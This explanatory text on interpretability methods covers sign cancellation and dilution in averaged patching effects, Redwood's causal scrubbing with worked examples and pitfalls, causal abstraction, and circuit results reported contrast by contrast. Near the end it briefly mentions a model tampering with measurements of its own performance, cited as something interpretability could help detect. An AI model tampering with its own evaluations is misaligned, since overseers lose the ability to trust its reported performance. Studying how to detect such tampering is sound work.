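The ratio is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel exactly. Kramár and colleagues found frequent cancellation on indirect object identification in models of several sizes, but they didn't measure how many important components it would hide. They defined a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but their fast estimate averages the absolute values of the individual effects, partly to avoid missing components whose effects cancel.

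Scores of opposite sign can also cancel within a single contrast if a method sums an edge's scores over all token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once summing their absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries. Lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed in only 3.9%, so sampling explains little of the change.

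*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a milder effect on prompts with a repeated passage, where 7–13% of the total score cancelled across positions. The severity of the problem therefore varies, and researchers can check it by computing the cancellation ratio, which needs no further runs of the model.

Common methods handle signs differently. When Gong and colleagues compared their search for backup heads with older scores, they followed the published conventions. One older score averages the absolute values from each example, while another adds up signed values and takes the absolute value at the end. Comparing two such methods therefore partly measures the difference in how they average.

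### Dilution

A component can also have a small average because most contrasts never change its activation. Take 100 contrasts in the toy model, of which 99 flip N and one flips T. The averaged effects are:

A: (99 × −2 + 1 × 0) / 100 = −1.98

B: (99 × 0 + 1 × 3) / 100 = 0.03

B has the largest effect on any single contrast, but its average effect is 66 times smaller than A's. Taking absolute values doesn't help because no effects cancel here.

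A contrast is revealing for a component if the component's effect on it exceeds the detection threshold. If a share p of the contrasts in the family are revealing, and the effect is s on those and 0 on the others, the average effect is p × s. With a threshold of 0.1 on the average, B would pass only if more than 3.3% of the contrasts flipped T. A sample of 10,000 contrasts with the same proportions would also average 0.03. That might be enough to show that the average is statistically different from zero, but B would still rank far below A by average effect.

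Haklay and colleagues found the same problem with token positions. Summing absolute scores across positions favours edges with a small effect at many positions over edges with a large effect at one. When they instead ranked edges by their highest absolute score at any position, 17.5% of the top 1% of edges differed, compared with 3.6% between subsets of the data.

### Other summaries

A researcher can replace the plain average with a summary that is less prone to cancellation or dilution, but such a summary also gives more weight to noise. Patching one contrast gives an exact result, though a corrupted sentence often differs from the clean one in irrelevant ways that push the output slightly up or down.

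The next table shows four components over 100 contrasts. A and B have the effects above, and the third component has an effect of +1 on half the contrasts and −1 on the other half. The fourth plays no part in the behaviour but has small incidental effects, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2.

| Summary | A | B | +1 and −1 | Incidental effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.98 | 0.03 | 0 | about 0, give or take 0.02 |
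| Mean absolute effect | 1.98 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Root mean square | 1.99 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 95th percentile of absolute effects | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Maximum absolute effect | 2 | 3 | 1 | about 0.54 |

The mean absolute effect avoids cancellation, but it ranks B below the component with only incidental effects. Noise also biases it, and more data can't remove that bias. As the sample grows, positive and negative noise cancel in the plain mean, which approaches 0, while the mean absolute effect approaches 0.16.

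The root mean square gives large effects more weight and puts B slightly above the noise. Its square equals the squared mean plus the variance of the effects, so a high value can reflect a consistent effect or a very variable one. Guo and colleagues used the mean squared effect, which ranks components in the same order as the root mean square. By that score, the first MLP layer ranked first among the 24 groups of components they compared on factual recall, but it ranked only 9th to 13th by zero ablation and two other standard scores. Squaring alone doesn't explain the difference, because the layer's mean squared effect was 2.3 times as large when they swapped its activation as when they set it to zero.

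An upper quantile, such as the 95th percentile, ignores the size of the effects above its cutoff. The 95th percentile therefore misses any component that fewer than 5% of contrasts reveal, however large its effect on those contrasts. For the same reason, a few strange contrasts can't change it much.

The maximum is the only summary in the table that ranks B first. It needs just one revealing contrast, but a single faulty contrast can also put a useless component at the top. The maximum of pure noise also grows with the number of contrasts, from about 0.54 for 100 to about 0.8 for 10,000, so a fixed threshold produces more false alarms in a larger contrast family. A researcher can reduce this problem by testing the most extreme results on new contrasts of the same type. B would have an effect of +3 again every time T changed from 0 to 1, while a chance result would usually shrink.

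The median does the opposite and ignores anything that happens in fewer than half of the contrasts. Méloux and colleagues compared it with the sum, which ranks components the same way as the mean, and left the rest of the method unchanged. For indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit had six edges and the other had seven, and they shared only two. For subject-verb agreement, the median gave 21 edges, all among the 25 that the sum gave. On each task, the two circuits had the same error, so a researcher could not have learned from faithfulness scores that the choice of summary had changed the circuit.

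### Averaging over input formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether averaging over very different inputs selects components that do the same thing on all of them. They wrote prompts for seven concepts, such as antonyms, translation and the past tense, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, the same type of question in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They ran the resulting 21 datasets, of 50 prompts each, on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

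Opiełka and colleagues used clean prompts that gave examples of a concept, such as "hot" paired with "cold" and "big" with "small", followed by a new word. The corrupted prompts broke the relation by pairing "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". They averaged each head's activation over clean prompts, patched this average into the corrupted run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then averaged these effects within each dataset and then across datasets, which gave each pairing of concept and format the same weight.

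Most heads had an average effect close to zero, and a few had a large one. Adding up the outputs of the top heads gives a function vector, which earlier work had often treated as an abstract representation of a task. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors depend heavily on format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even when the concepts differed. Vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

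They also selected heads with representational similarity analysis, which involves no patching. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts, then measured how well these similarities matched a table marking which pairs shared a concept, regardless of format. A head scores highly if its outputs for antonym questions are similar in English, in French and in multiple-choice form, but differ from its outputs for questions about other concepts.

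The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any of the four models, and their top 20 had between zero and four heads in common. However, the top heads were in similar layers.

What the average measures partly explains this. A head gets a high average if patching it helps in many datasets, even if its activation is completely different in each format. It can also get one if patching it helps a great deal in only some datasets. When Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 70B separately for each format, only three were in the top ten for all three formats, and six were in the top ten for multiple choice alone.

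The contrasts might have favoured format-specific heads because the clean and corrupted prompts always had the same format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore patched activations from one format into another, in all six combinations. In every combination, the top five heads in Llama 3.1 70B included one to four of the original function-vector heads and none of the top five heads from the similarity analysis. But in the two combinations that patched from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts, even the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.01 or 0.02, so there was little effect of any kind to detect.

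Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the heads with the most abstract representations are not the ones that drive performance. They leave open whether these heads are a backup, in which case patching them one at a time would show little effect under any contrast. They also added the heads' outputs to the residual stream of prompts that mixed two concepts. On one prompt, the model was about to translate "salty" into French. Adding the sum of the abstract heads' outputs on multiple-choice antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points, while adding the function vector from the same prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. The added vectors were ten times their normal size, so this shows that later layers can respond to the abstract heads' outputs, but not that they do in ordinary use.

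## How does causal scrubbing resample whole distributions of activations?

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests an explanation of the whole network, whereas an average over contrasts measures one component at a time. Each run replaces the activations of many components at once with activations from different inputs. The explanation determines which replacements are allowed, because it implies that some differences between inputs don't matter for some components. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well with the replacements as without them.

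For example, if a head only detects whether a noun is plural, its activation on one plural noun should work as well as its activation on any other. The hypothesis and the dataset therefore determine the contrast family, and the researcher doesn't choose corrupted inputs separately. Resampling ablation of a single component is a special case where the hypothesis is that the component doesn't matter and everything else might.

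### The parts of a hypothesis

In *Causal scrubbing*, the researcher first picks a dataset D and a function f that gives a number for every input, usually the model's loss. The aim is to explain the average of f over D. A hypothesis then has three parts:

- G is a graph of the model's computation. Its nodes are computations and its edges show which results feed into which. G must give the same value as f on every input in D.
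- I is the interpretation, a graph whose nodes compute simple features of the input, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- c is the correspondence, which matches each node of I to a different node of G. Wherever I has an edge, G must have an edge between the matching nodes.

Nodes of G with a match in I are important, and the hypothesis implies that the rest are unimportant for the behaviour. An edge can also be unimportant, for instance if a head receives three numbers but uses only one.

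The correspondence implies only that two inputs with the same value at a node of I are interchangeable at the matching node of G, without specifying how an activation encodes a feature. Causal scrubbing tests this claim of interchangeability.

Researchers may rewrite G in any equivalent form. For example, they can split an activation a into an estimate b and an error a − b, then claim that only the estimate matters. This allows very precise hypotheses but also empty ones, since a lookup table of the model's outputs is also an equivalent graph. *Causal scrubbing* accepts this because the method is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it is enlightening.

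### The recursion

The algorithm starts at the output and moves back towards the input. The parents of a node are the nodes that feed into it.

1. Draw a reference input at random from D and begin at the output node.
2. For each important parent of the current node, draw a new input at random from those in D that agree with the reference on the value of the matching node in I.
3. Make the new input the reference for that parent, and repeat from step 2 with the parent's own parents, until the recursion reaches the model's input.
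4. For the unimportant parents of the current node, draw one input from the whole of D and use their activations on it.
5. Compute the current node from this mixture of activations.

Repeating this for many reference inputs and averaging f gives the scrubbed expectation, which the researcher compares with the ordinary average.

For each node, causal scrubbing samples one random input and uses it for all of the node's unimportant parents. If it sampled a separate input for each unimportant parent, the result would depend on whether the researcher had represented an attention layer as one node or as one node per head. Sampling separately for each parent allows more replacements and so tests a more specific hypothesis, but it also destroys correlations that the model may rely on.

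### One run by hand

*Causal scrubbing* illustrates the recursion with a small model. Nodes A, B and C each receive three numbers, and node D combines their outputs. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, D registers whether either check succeeded, and C and the third number don't matter. The function f is the loss of D's output against a True or False label.

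Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7, True). At least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so D may take its activation from any input for which this also holds. Let the draw be (8, 0, 4, True), which becomes the reference for A, B and C. On this input the first check succeeds and the second fails. The remaining draws could be these:

| Node | What the draw must match | Input drawn | Numbers the node receives |
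|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number greater than 3 | (6, 2, 9, True) | 6, with 1 and 5 from a random input |
| B | Second number not greater than 3 | (7, 3, 1, True) | 3, with 4 and 8 from another random input |
| C | Nothing | (2, 9, 5, True) | 2, 9 and 5 |

If the hypothesis is right, A signals yes, B signals no, and D signals yes, which matches the reference label. The reference supplies only this label. The numbers fed to the network come from five other inputs, not from the reference's own 5, 6 and 7.

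Such a run can expose redundant components that noising a single clean input would miss. On (5, 6, 7) both checks succeed, so switching B to "no" wouldn't change D's answer. In the scrubbed run B is already "no", so the answer depends on A.

The earlier toy model, y = 2A + 3B + max(C1, C2), shows the same advantage. Suppose all eight inputs are equally likely, and a hypothesis describes A, B and C2 correctly but treats C1 as unimportant. When the reference has F = 0, C2 is 0, but the randomly drawn C1 is 1 half the time, which raises y by 1. So the output is wrong in a quarter of the runs, although noising C1 on a clean input with F = 1 had no effect.

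The backup version of C2 remains hidden, however, because it is 0 on every real input and resampling never changes it.

### The distribution of scrubbed inputs

Redwood describes all the replacements at once by redrawing G as a tree with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. The copies are identical in an ordinary run but can differ in a scrubbed run, so the hypothesis defines a probability distribution over combinations of inputs.

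*Causal scrubbing* proves two facts about this distribution, after adding the unimportant nodes to I with a single constant value. First, the values entering each node of I have the same joint distribution as when I runs on one ordinary input. For example, if the first two numbers in the data tend to exceed 3 together, the inputs supplied to A and B still do so in the scrubbed runs.

Second, the scrubbed distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions that satisfy this constraint, so the copies keep only the correlations that the interpretation requires. If the three numbers are independent digits, A, B and C receive the same three digits in an ordinary run, but nine independent digits across scrubbed runs.

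The proof works backwards from the output. Take a node of I that receives values u and outputs v, and let w be the values elsewhere along a cut through the tree. Since v is a function of u,

H(u, w) = H(v, w) + H(u) − H(v) − MI(u; w | v)

where H is entropy and MI(u; w | v) is the information that u and w share once v is known. The constraint fixes H(u) and H(v), and the previous step has already made H(v, w) as large as possible. Scrubbing draws u at random given v alone, so the last term is zero, its smallest possible value. H(u, w) is therefore as large as the constraint allows. Repeating this step up to the inputs proves the result.

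The theorem makes the choice of contrast family less arbitrary, but maximizing entropy doesn't maximize damage. The algorithm draws each permitted replacement about as often as its input occurs in the data, so a rare but harmful replacement has little influence on the average.

### The share of loss recovered

The scrubbed loss needs a scale. Redwood's is the share of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

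L_model is the intact model's loss and L_scrubbed is its loss under scrubbing. L_random is the loss after randomly shuffling the labels, which is the loss expected under the hypothesis that the output is unrelated to the input. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, but the score can be negative or exceed 100%, and Redwood warns against reading it as a fraction.

The first experiment, on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, shows why. The model's loss was 0.0003, but with shuffled labels it rose to 4.30 because the model was still very confident and often wrong. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so predicting a 26% chance of balance for every string would give a loss of about 0.57 (assuming natural logarithms) and recover 87% of the difference between those two losses. Redwood knew that its baseline was worse than an uninformed but calibrated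 guess. It chose the baseline because it wanted to explain why the model makes its particular guesses.

### The parenthesis checker

A string of parentheses is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and if, reading from the right, every opening parenthesis comes after a closing one that matches it. The transformer had three layers with two heads each and took inputs of up to 40 parentheses. Redwood hypothesized that two heads check the counts, while a third checks the nesting at every position.

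*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer draft of the same work by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, gives the losses for each version. Every experiment used 2,000 scrubbed inputs.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads check the count, a third checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The counting heads also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
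| Adds how the counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adds instead how the nesting head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Adds both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The hypothesis in the first row scored 88% even though it omits something that the counting heads do. Chan and colleagues note that this score alone would not have shown that the hypothesis needed improving. They added the check for an opening parenthesis because they had already studied the model by other means.

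The last three rows show that a more specific hypothesis can score lower. It allows more replacements, so each small inaccuracy has more chances to do damage. The hypothesis that scored 72% combined up to 51 inputs in one run: four for each counting head, 42 for the nesting head (one for each position) and one for everything else.

The nesting head was especially sensitive because it checks for a failure at any position, so one misleading activation among about 40 can make it reject a balanced string. When Chan and colleagues first drew a separate input for each position, the model recovered only 77%, and its loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. They then changed the interpretation to allow for an earlier head that attends slightly to the wrong side of each position, which raised the score to 84%.

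The counting part was less sensitive. Under the hypothesis, the counting heads get the proportion of opening parentheses from a particular head in the first layer. Replacing that head's output with its output on an unrelated string left 84%, compared with 88% when the replacement string agreed with the original on the count test. This difference of four points supports the claimed role, but only slightly.

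### Induction heads

The second experiment was on induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and has now reached "Mrs. Durs". In the standard account, a head in the first layer copies information about the earlier "urs" to the position of "ley". An induction head in the second layer uses the current "urs" to find that position and copies "ley" to the output.

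An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions to determine where to attend, and it copies values from the positions it attends to. The naive hypothesis was that queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, while keys depend only on the token just before theirs, which the first-layer head carries forward.

Chan and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model without MLPs, on web text whose last token often makes induction useful. When they gave both induction heads activations from an unrelated text, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages here are relative to this gap of 0.053, so they are not comparable with those for the parenthesis checker.

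| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves several first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

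Leaving heads intact gives a good score but explains nothing about them, so Chan and colleagues instead made a specific claim about what three of the heads do, deliberately accepting the drop from 91% to 86%. Adding a rule for punctuation and a few other tokens raised the final score to 89%.

The result is stronger evidence against the textbook account of induction heads than against their existence. Each of the three parts of the naive hypothesis recovered at least half of the gap on its own, though even the best part, for the values, was slightly wrong. The errors became much more serious when all three parts were tested together. The experiments used only one unrelated text for each reference text, so they tested fewer combinations than the full recursion allows.

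### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

A hypothesis can recover all of the loss and still be false. The simplest reason is that it allows too few replacements to be tested properly. If every node of I records the whole input, the algorithm can only replace each activation with an identical one, so the score is always 100%.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on artificial graphs whose true workings were known. The method correctly identified true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was, but it couldn't show whether a hypothesis was specific enough. It also didn't distinguish between hypotheses that give the same outputs. A reply to the paper qualifies the last finding with the example of the sorting algorithms quicksort and mergesort. If the graph I has a single node for the whole sort, either description passes.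 If I contains the intermediate steps of quicksort, it should fail on a model that uses mergesort.

#### Correlated features and missing data

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset, because inputs that agree on one also agree on the other. For example, if no input has 4 as its first number, "greater than 3" and "greater than 4" allow the same replacements. Drawing more samples from the same dataset won't help. Features that are correlated but don't always occur together get similar scores, as in the first row for the parenthesis checker.

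The dataset also has to contain suitable replacements. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a text with a particular first name at three specified positions and a particular surname at three others. Probably only one such text exists on the web. The text can then only be replaced with itself, so the hypothesis passes without being tested. The same happens with continuous features, since two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. Redwood experimented with a generalised version in which a hypothesis makes some replacements more likely than others, but had not resolved its conceptual problems.

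#### Cancellation

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, false passes came mainly from cancellation, where scrubbing improves performance on some inputs and worsens it on others, so the average stays the same.

The model with two number checks can show this exactly. Suppose the numbers are independent digits from 0 to 9, and the label is True whenever the first or second digit is greater than 3. A actually checks whether the first digit is greater than 4, but under the hypothesis it still checks whether that digit is greater than 3. The intact model is wrong whenever the first digit is 4 and the second is at most 3, which happens on 4% of inputs.

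Under scrubbing, an input such as (4, 0, 7) usually receives a different first digit, and the model gets it right. An input such as (8, 0, 4) occasionally receives a 4 in a combination that the model gets wrong. Every input labelled True now has a 4.8% chance of error. Since 84% of inputs have this label, the overall error rate is still 4%, and the hypothesis passes with a perfect score.

Comparing the errors input by input would expose it, because the error rate on (4, 0, 7) falls from 100% to 4.8%, but causal scrubbing compares only averages. If the labels instead followed the model's actual rule, so that the intact model was never wrong, the same hypothesis would raise the error rate from 0% to 7.6%.

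#### Ignored inhibition

A hypothesis can also pass because it omits components such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. Chan and colleagues imagine an induction head that adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, an inhibitory head that subtracts 3, and other components that add 3. The total is 10, so a hypothesis that includes only the induction head predicts the correct total but omits the other two mechanisms.

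They didn't expect omissions to cancel so neatly very often, but a researcher who keeps adding helpful components until the prediction matches the model could arrive at such a hypothesis by accident. They thought this was less likely when the measure is the loss on the training distribution, because training would tend to remove a component that only does harm there.

#### Independent draws that reduce noise

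Scrubbing can also improve a model by breaking a correlation that hurts it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a neuron that represents two features and so produces an interference term, 2cdx₁x₂, where c and d are weights. A researcher could rewrite the term as two equal halves, cdx₁x₂ + cdx₁x₂, and treat both as unimportant. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the original term has variance 4c²d². Computing the two halves on different inputs reduces the variance to 2c²d², so the model appears to have only half as much noise.

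This happened with the parenthesis checker. Chan and colleagues took a hypothesis about the nesting head that had scored 77% and made it more specific by splitting the head's input at each position into several terms. More replacements should have lowered the score, but it rose to 81% with two separate draws per position and to 84% with four. Mixing terms from several strings diluted the misleading signals that could make the head reject a balanced string. They concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

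#### Smuggled information

In the most extreme case, the hypothesis supplies answers that the model cannot compute. Chan and colleagues describe a game in which a model guesses a binary digit it cannot compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" earns 0 in either kind of round. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and abstain in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if both are equally common.

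A false hypothesis could be that the model outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct answer in hard ones. For a hard round whose answer is 1, the algorithm looks for inputs where the hypothesis gives 1. Half of these are hard rounds, where the model abstains. The others are easy rounds in which it guessed 1, and that guess now counts as correct and scores 10 points. The average for hard rounds rises from 0 to 5, while the average for easy rounds falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed model scores about 2.6 points per round, ten times as much as the real one, and such a gain could conceal a large loss elsewhere.

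### An adversary

Inhibition, noise and smuggled information all arise because the hypothesis ignores a correlation that makes the real model perform worse. As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific about what matters. The adversary submits a second hypothesis, and the researcher reruns the test with only the replacements that both hypotheses allow. If the result changes considerably, the original hypothesis omitted something important.

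In the inhibition example, the adversary adds the inhibitory head, and the predicted logit falls from 10 to 7, which reveals that 3 is missing. For the nesting head, the adversary requires all terms at a position to come from the same string, and the score returns to 77%. In the guessing game, the adversary requires hard rounds to take replacements only from hard rounds, and the unearned points disappear.

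An adversary can only forbid replacements, so this remedy cannot separate features that never differ in the dataset. It also would not help with the two digit checks, where supplying the correct threshold leaves the average error at 4%.

Redwood also had not solved the practical problem of combining a researcher's hypothesis with an adversary's when the two rewrite the model's graph in incompatible forms. Chan and colleagues suspected that rejecting every false explanation is computationally intractable, so they compared interpretations to arguments that later arguments can overturn, rather than to proofs that a computer can check conclusively.

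### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing resembles causal abstraction, an older method that also links a network to a simpler model and tests the link by exchanging activations. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces an early version of the method to 2020 and its theory to 2019 work by Beckers and Halpern. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) generalised this theory and proposed it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

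Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing differ mainly in the prediction they test. Causal abstraction changes a value in the simple model and the matching activation in the network, then checks whether both outputs change in the same way. For example, both number checks fail on the input (1, 2, 7). If A receives its activation from (8, 0, 4), the interpretation predicts that the answer changes from False to True, so the network's output should too. Causal scrubbing never makes this replacement, because the interpretation gives A different values on the two inputs.

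Causal scrubbing also never compares the network's output with the interpretation's. A hypothesis in which D registers that *neither* number is greater than 3 groups the inputs the same way as the correct hypothesis, so it gets the same score. Causal abstraction would reject this hypothesis if the network and the interpretation had to give the same kind of output. However, causal scrubbing can supply different inputs to separate paths from the same component, which tests for correlations that causal abstraction leaves in place.

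*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* concludes that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. In the comments on *Causal scrubbing*, Erik Jenner compared two of these methods and was unsure how common or serious such disagreements are. Another commenter suggested adding replacements that should change the behaviour. A reply said this could be useful but warned that such replacements could put the model in unnatural states, where even a correct hypothesis might fail.

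### Reception

A few months after publication, one of the Redwood researchers wrote that their biggest regret was having believed they could interpret the scores. They would have taken 95% as a sign that an explanation was basically correct, but they couldn't say whether a much lower score meant the explanation had minor gaps or was too incomplete to use. *interpretability science* makes the related objection that a single percentage is hard to interpret without a reference distribution showing what scores to expect.

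Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, was harsher in a later review in the same thread. He still thought it was the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, and that nothing simpler would have worked, because giving a whole explanation one number requires applying every replacement at once. But he thought its main contribution was negative results. Induction heads had turned out to be less simple than many people claimed, and the team stopped working on interpretability a few months later.

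He said few others had adopted the method because it is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look bad, and the field had little interest in checking whether its explanations were faithful. He doubted that researchers would ever produce very faithful explanations of models beyond toy examples, so he recommended judging work on a model's internals by whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting when a model tampers with measurements of its own performance.

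One commenter had worried from the start that causal scrubbing might be too strict for a genuine circuit to pass. If so, low scores would partly reflect the strictness of the test rather than flaws in the explanations. The results are consistent with both an overly strict test and flawed explanations, since small inaccuracies accumulate when dozens of inputs contribute to a single run.

One commenter replying to Shlegeris agreed with his overall assessment but disputed that there had been so little follow-up. The commenter had used a version of the method to check explanations of small models that perform modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two interpretability challenges. Elsewhere in the thread, an ACDC author wrote that causal scrubbing had partly inspired ACDC, a method that searches for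 circuits automatically. Resampling ablation, causal scrubbing's core operation, is still used, for example in *Through the Looking Glass* in 2026.

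## What do results reported contrast by contrast show?

Researchers can report a component's effect separately for each contrast type instead of averaging across types. This reveals components that matter only on a rare contrast type, whose effects a pooled average would dilute. It also avoids having to choose how much weight each type gets. However, the report is longer, and each number is based on fewer contrasts.

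### Two tables

A report of results contrast by contrast needs two tables. The first has a row for each component and a column for each contrast type, and gives the average effect, an interval for that average and the number of contrasts. For the second, the researcher finds a circuit on each contrast type and measures its faithfulness on every type.

The toy model y = 2A + 3B + max(C1, C2) is small enough to fill in both. In this model, A copies N, B requires both N and T, and C1 and C2 copy F. Suppose a researcher uses four contrast types. Each changes one attribute in one direction, while the other two vary evenly across 100 clean inputs. The next table gives the average effects of noising, with 95% intervals where the effects vary.

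| Component | N from 1 to 0 | T from 0 to 1 | F from 1 to 0 | F from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1.5 (−1.8 to −1.2) | +1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) | 0 | 0 |
| C1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| C2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Contrasts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

B's averages combine effects of size 3 on half of the contrasts with effects of 0 on the rest, so effects can differ even within one contrast type. It therefore helps to also report the share of revealing contrasts, which is 0.5 for B in the first two columns.

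For the second table, each circuit consists of the components with a nonzero effect on one contrast type. Everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the corrupted input.

| Circuit found on | N from 1 to 0 | T from 0 to 1 | F from 1 to 0 | F from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N from 1 to 0: A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T from 0 to 1: B | 0.43 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F from 1 to 0: none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
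| F from 0 to 1: C1 and C2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit found by changing N also works when T changes, because it contains B. The circuit found by changing T fails when N changes, because it lacks A. The last row shows that C1 and C2 together are fully faithful when F changes from 1 to 0, although neither had an effect alone on that contrast in the first table. Testing circuits on other contrast types can therefore expose redundant components.

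If the researcher had instead pooled all 400 contrasts and averaged the absolute effects, since B's signed effects would cancel, the circuit would have contained all four components and scored 1 in every column. These faithfulness scores would not have shown that C1 and C2 do a separate job from A and B.

### One circuit for two tasks

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed that pooling can have this result in real language models. The paper tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. Each model did only the tasks on which it was reasonably accurate. In entity binding, the model gets a list such as "The coin is in box A, the pen is in box B" and has to output what one of the boxes contains.

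For each pair of tasks, Rai and colleagues built three sets of 600 examples: one from each task alone, and one with half from each. They scored the edges with EAP-IG, a method that uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each edge. They then averaged the scores over the examples and kept the top 5% of edges. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
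|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither separate circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the last row could easily conclude that Llama uses one mechanism for both.

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only about 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on addition. Many of the addition circuit's edges must therefore contribute little to its faithfulness score, so a circuit of the same size has room for a second mechanism.

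Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tested with EAP-IG. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. When single-task circuits were tested on the other task, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on indirect object identification, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The mixture didn't have to be balanced. With 30% of the examples from indirect object identification, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on that task as the single-task circuit.

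The effect depends partly on the scoring method. With EAP, a cruder gradient approximation, it appeared in seven of nine pairs. Addition and entity binding in Llama was one of the exceptions. The mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mostly left out entity binding. Patching every edge directly was computationally feasible only in GPT-2 small, where the mixed circuit scored 0.84 on indirect object identification and 0.46 on sequence completion. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that mechanisms can merge unnoticed, not that they merge in every mixture.

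### Variants of one task

Even a dataset for a single task may contain prompts that the model solves by different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some changed the difficulty, for instance by using longer lists of boxes or three names instead of two. Others changed the syntax or replaced names with labels such as "Person X". The rule for corrupting a prompt stayed much the same within each task, so these contrast types differ mainly in their clean inputs.

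They compared 136 pairs of variants across the three models, and the variants in each pair differed in only one respect. For each pair, they took the circuit found on one variant and tested it on 200 prompts from the other. They counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the second variant's own circuit and the gap was larger than resampling the test prompts could explain.

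| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Results differ widely between tasks. Circuits for sequence completion always transferred both ways, while those for indirect object identification did so in only three of 21 pairs.

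A circuit can transfer much better in one direction than in the other. With eight boxes in the list, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. In the other direction, the last-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, compared with 0.80 for the first box's own circuit. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, as in the toy model, or the two may be distinct but partly overlap.

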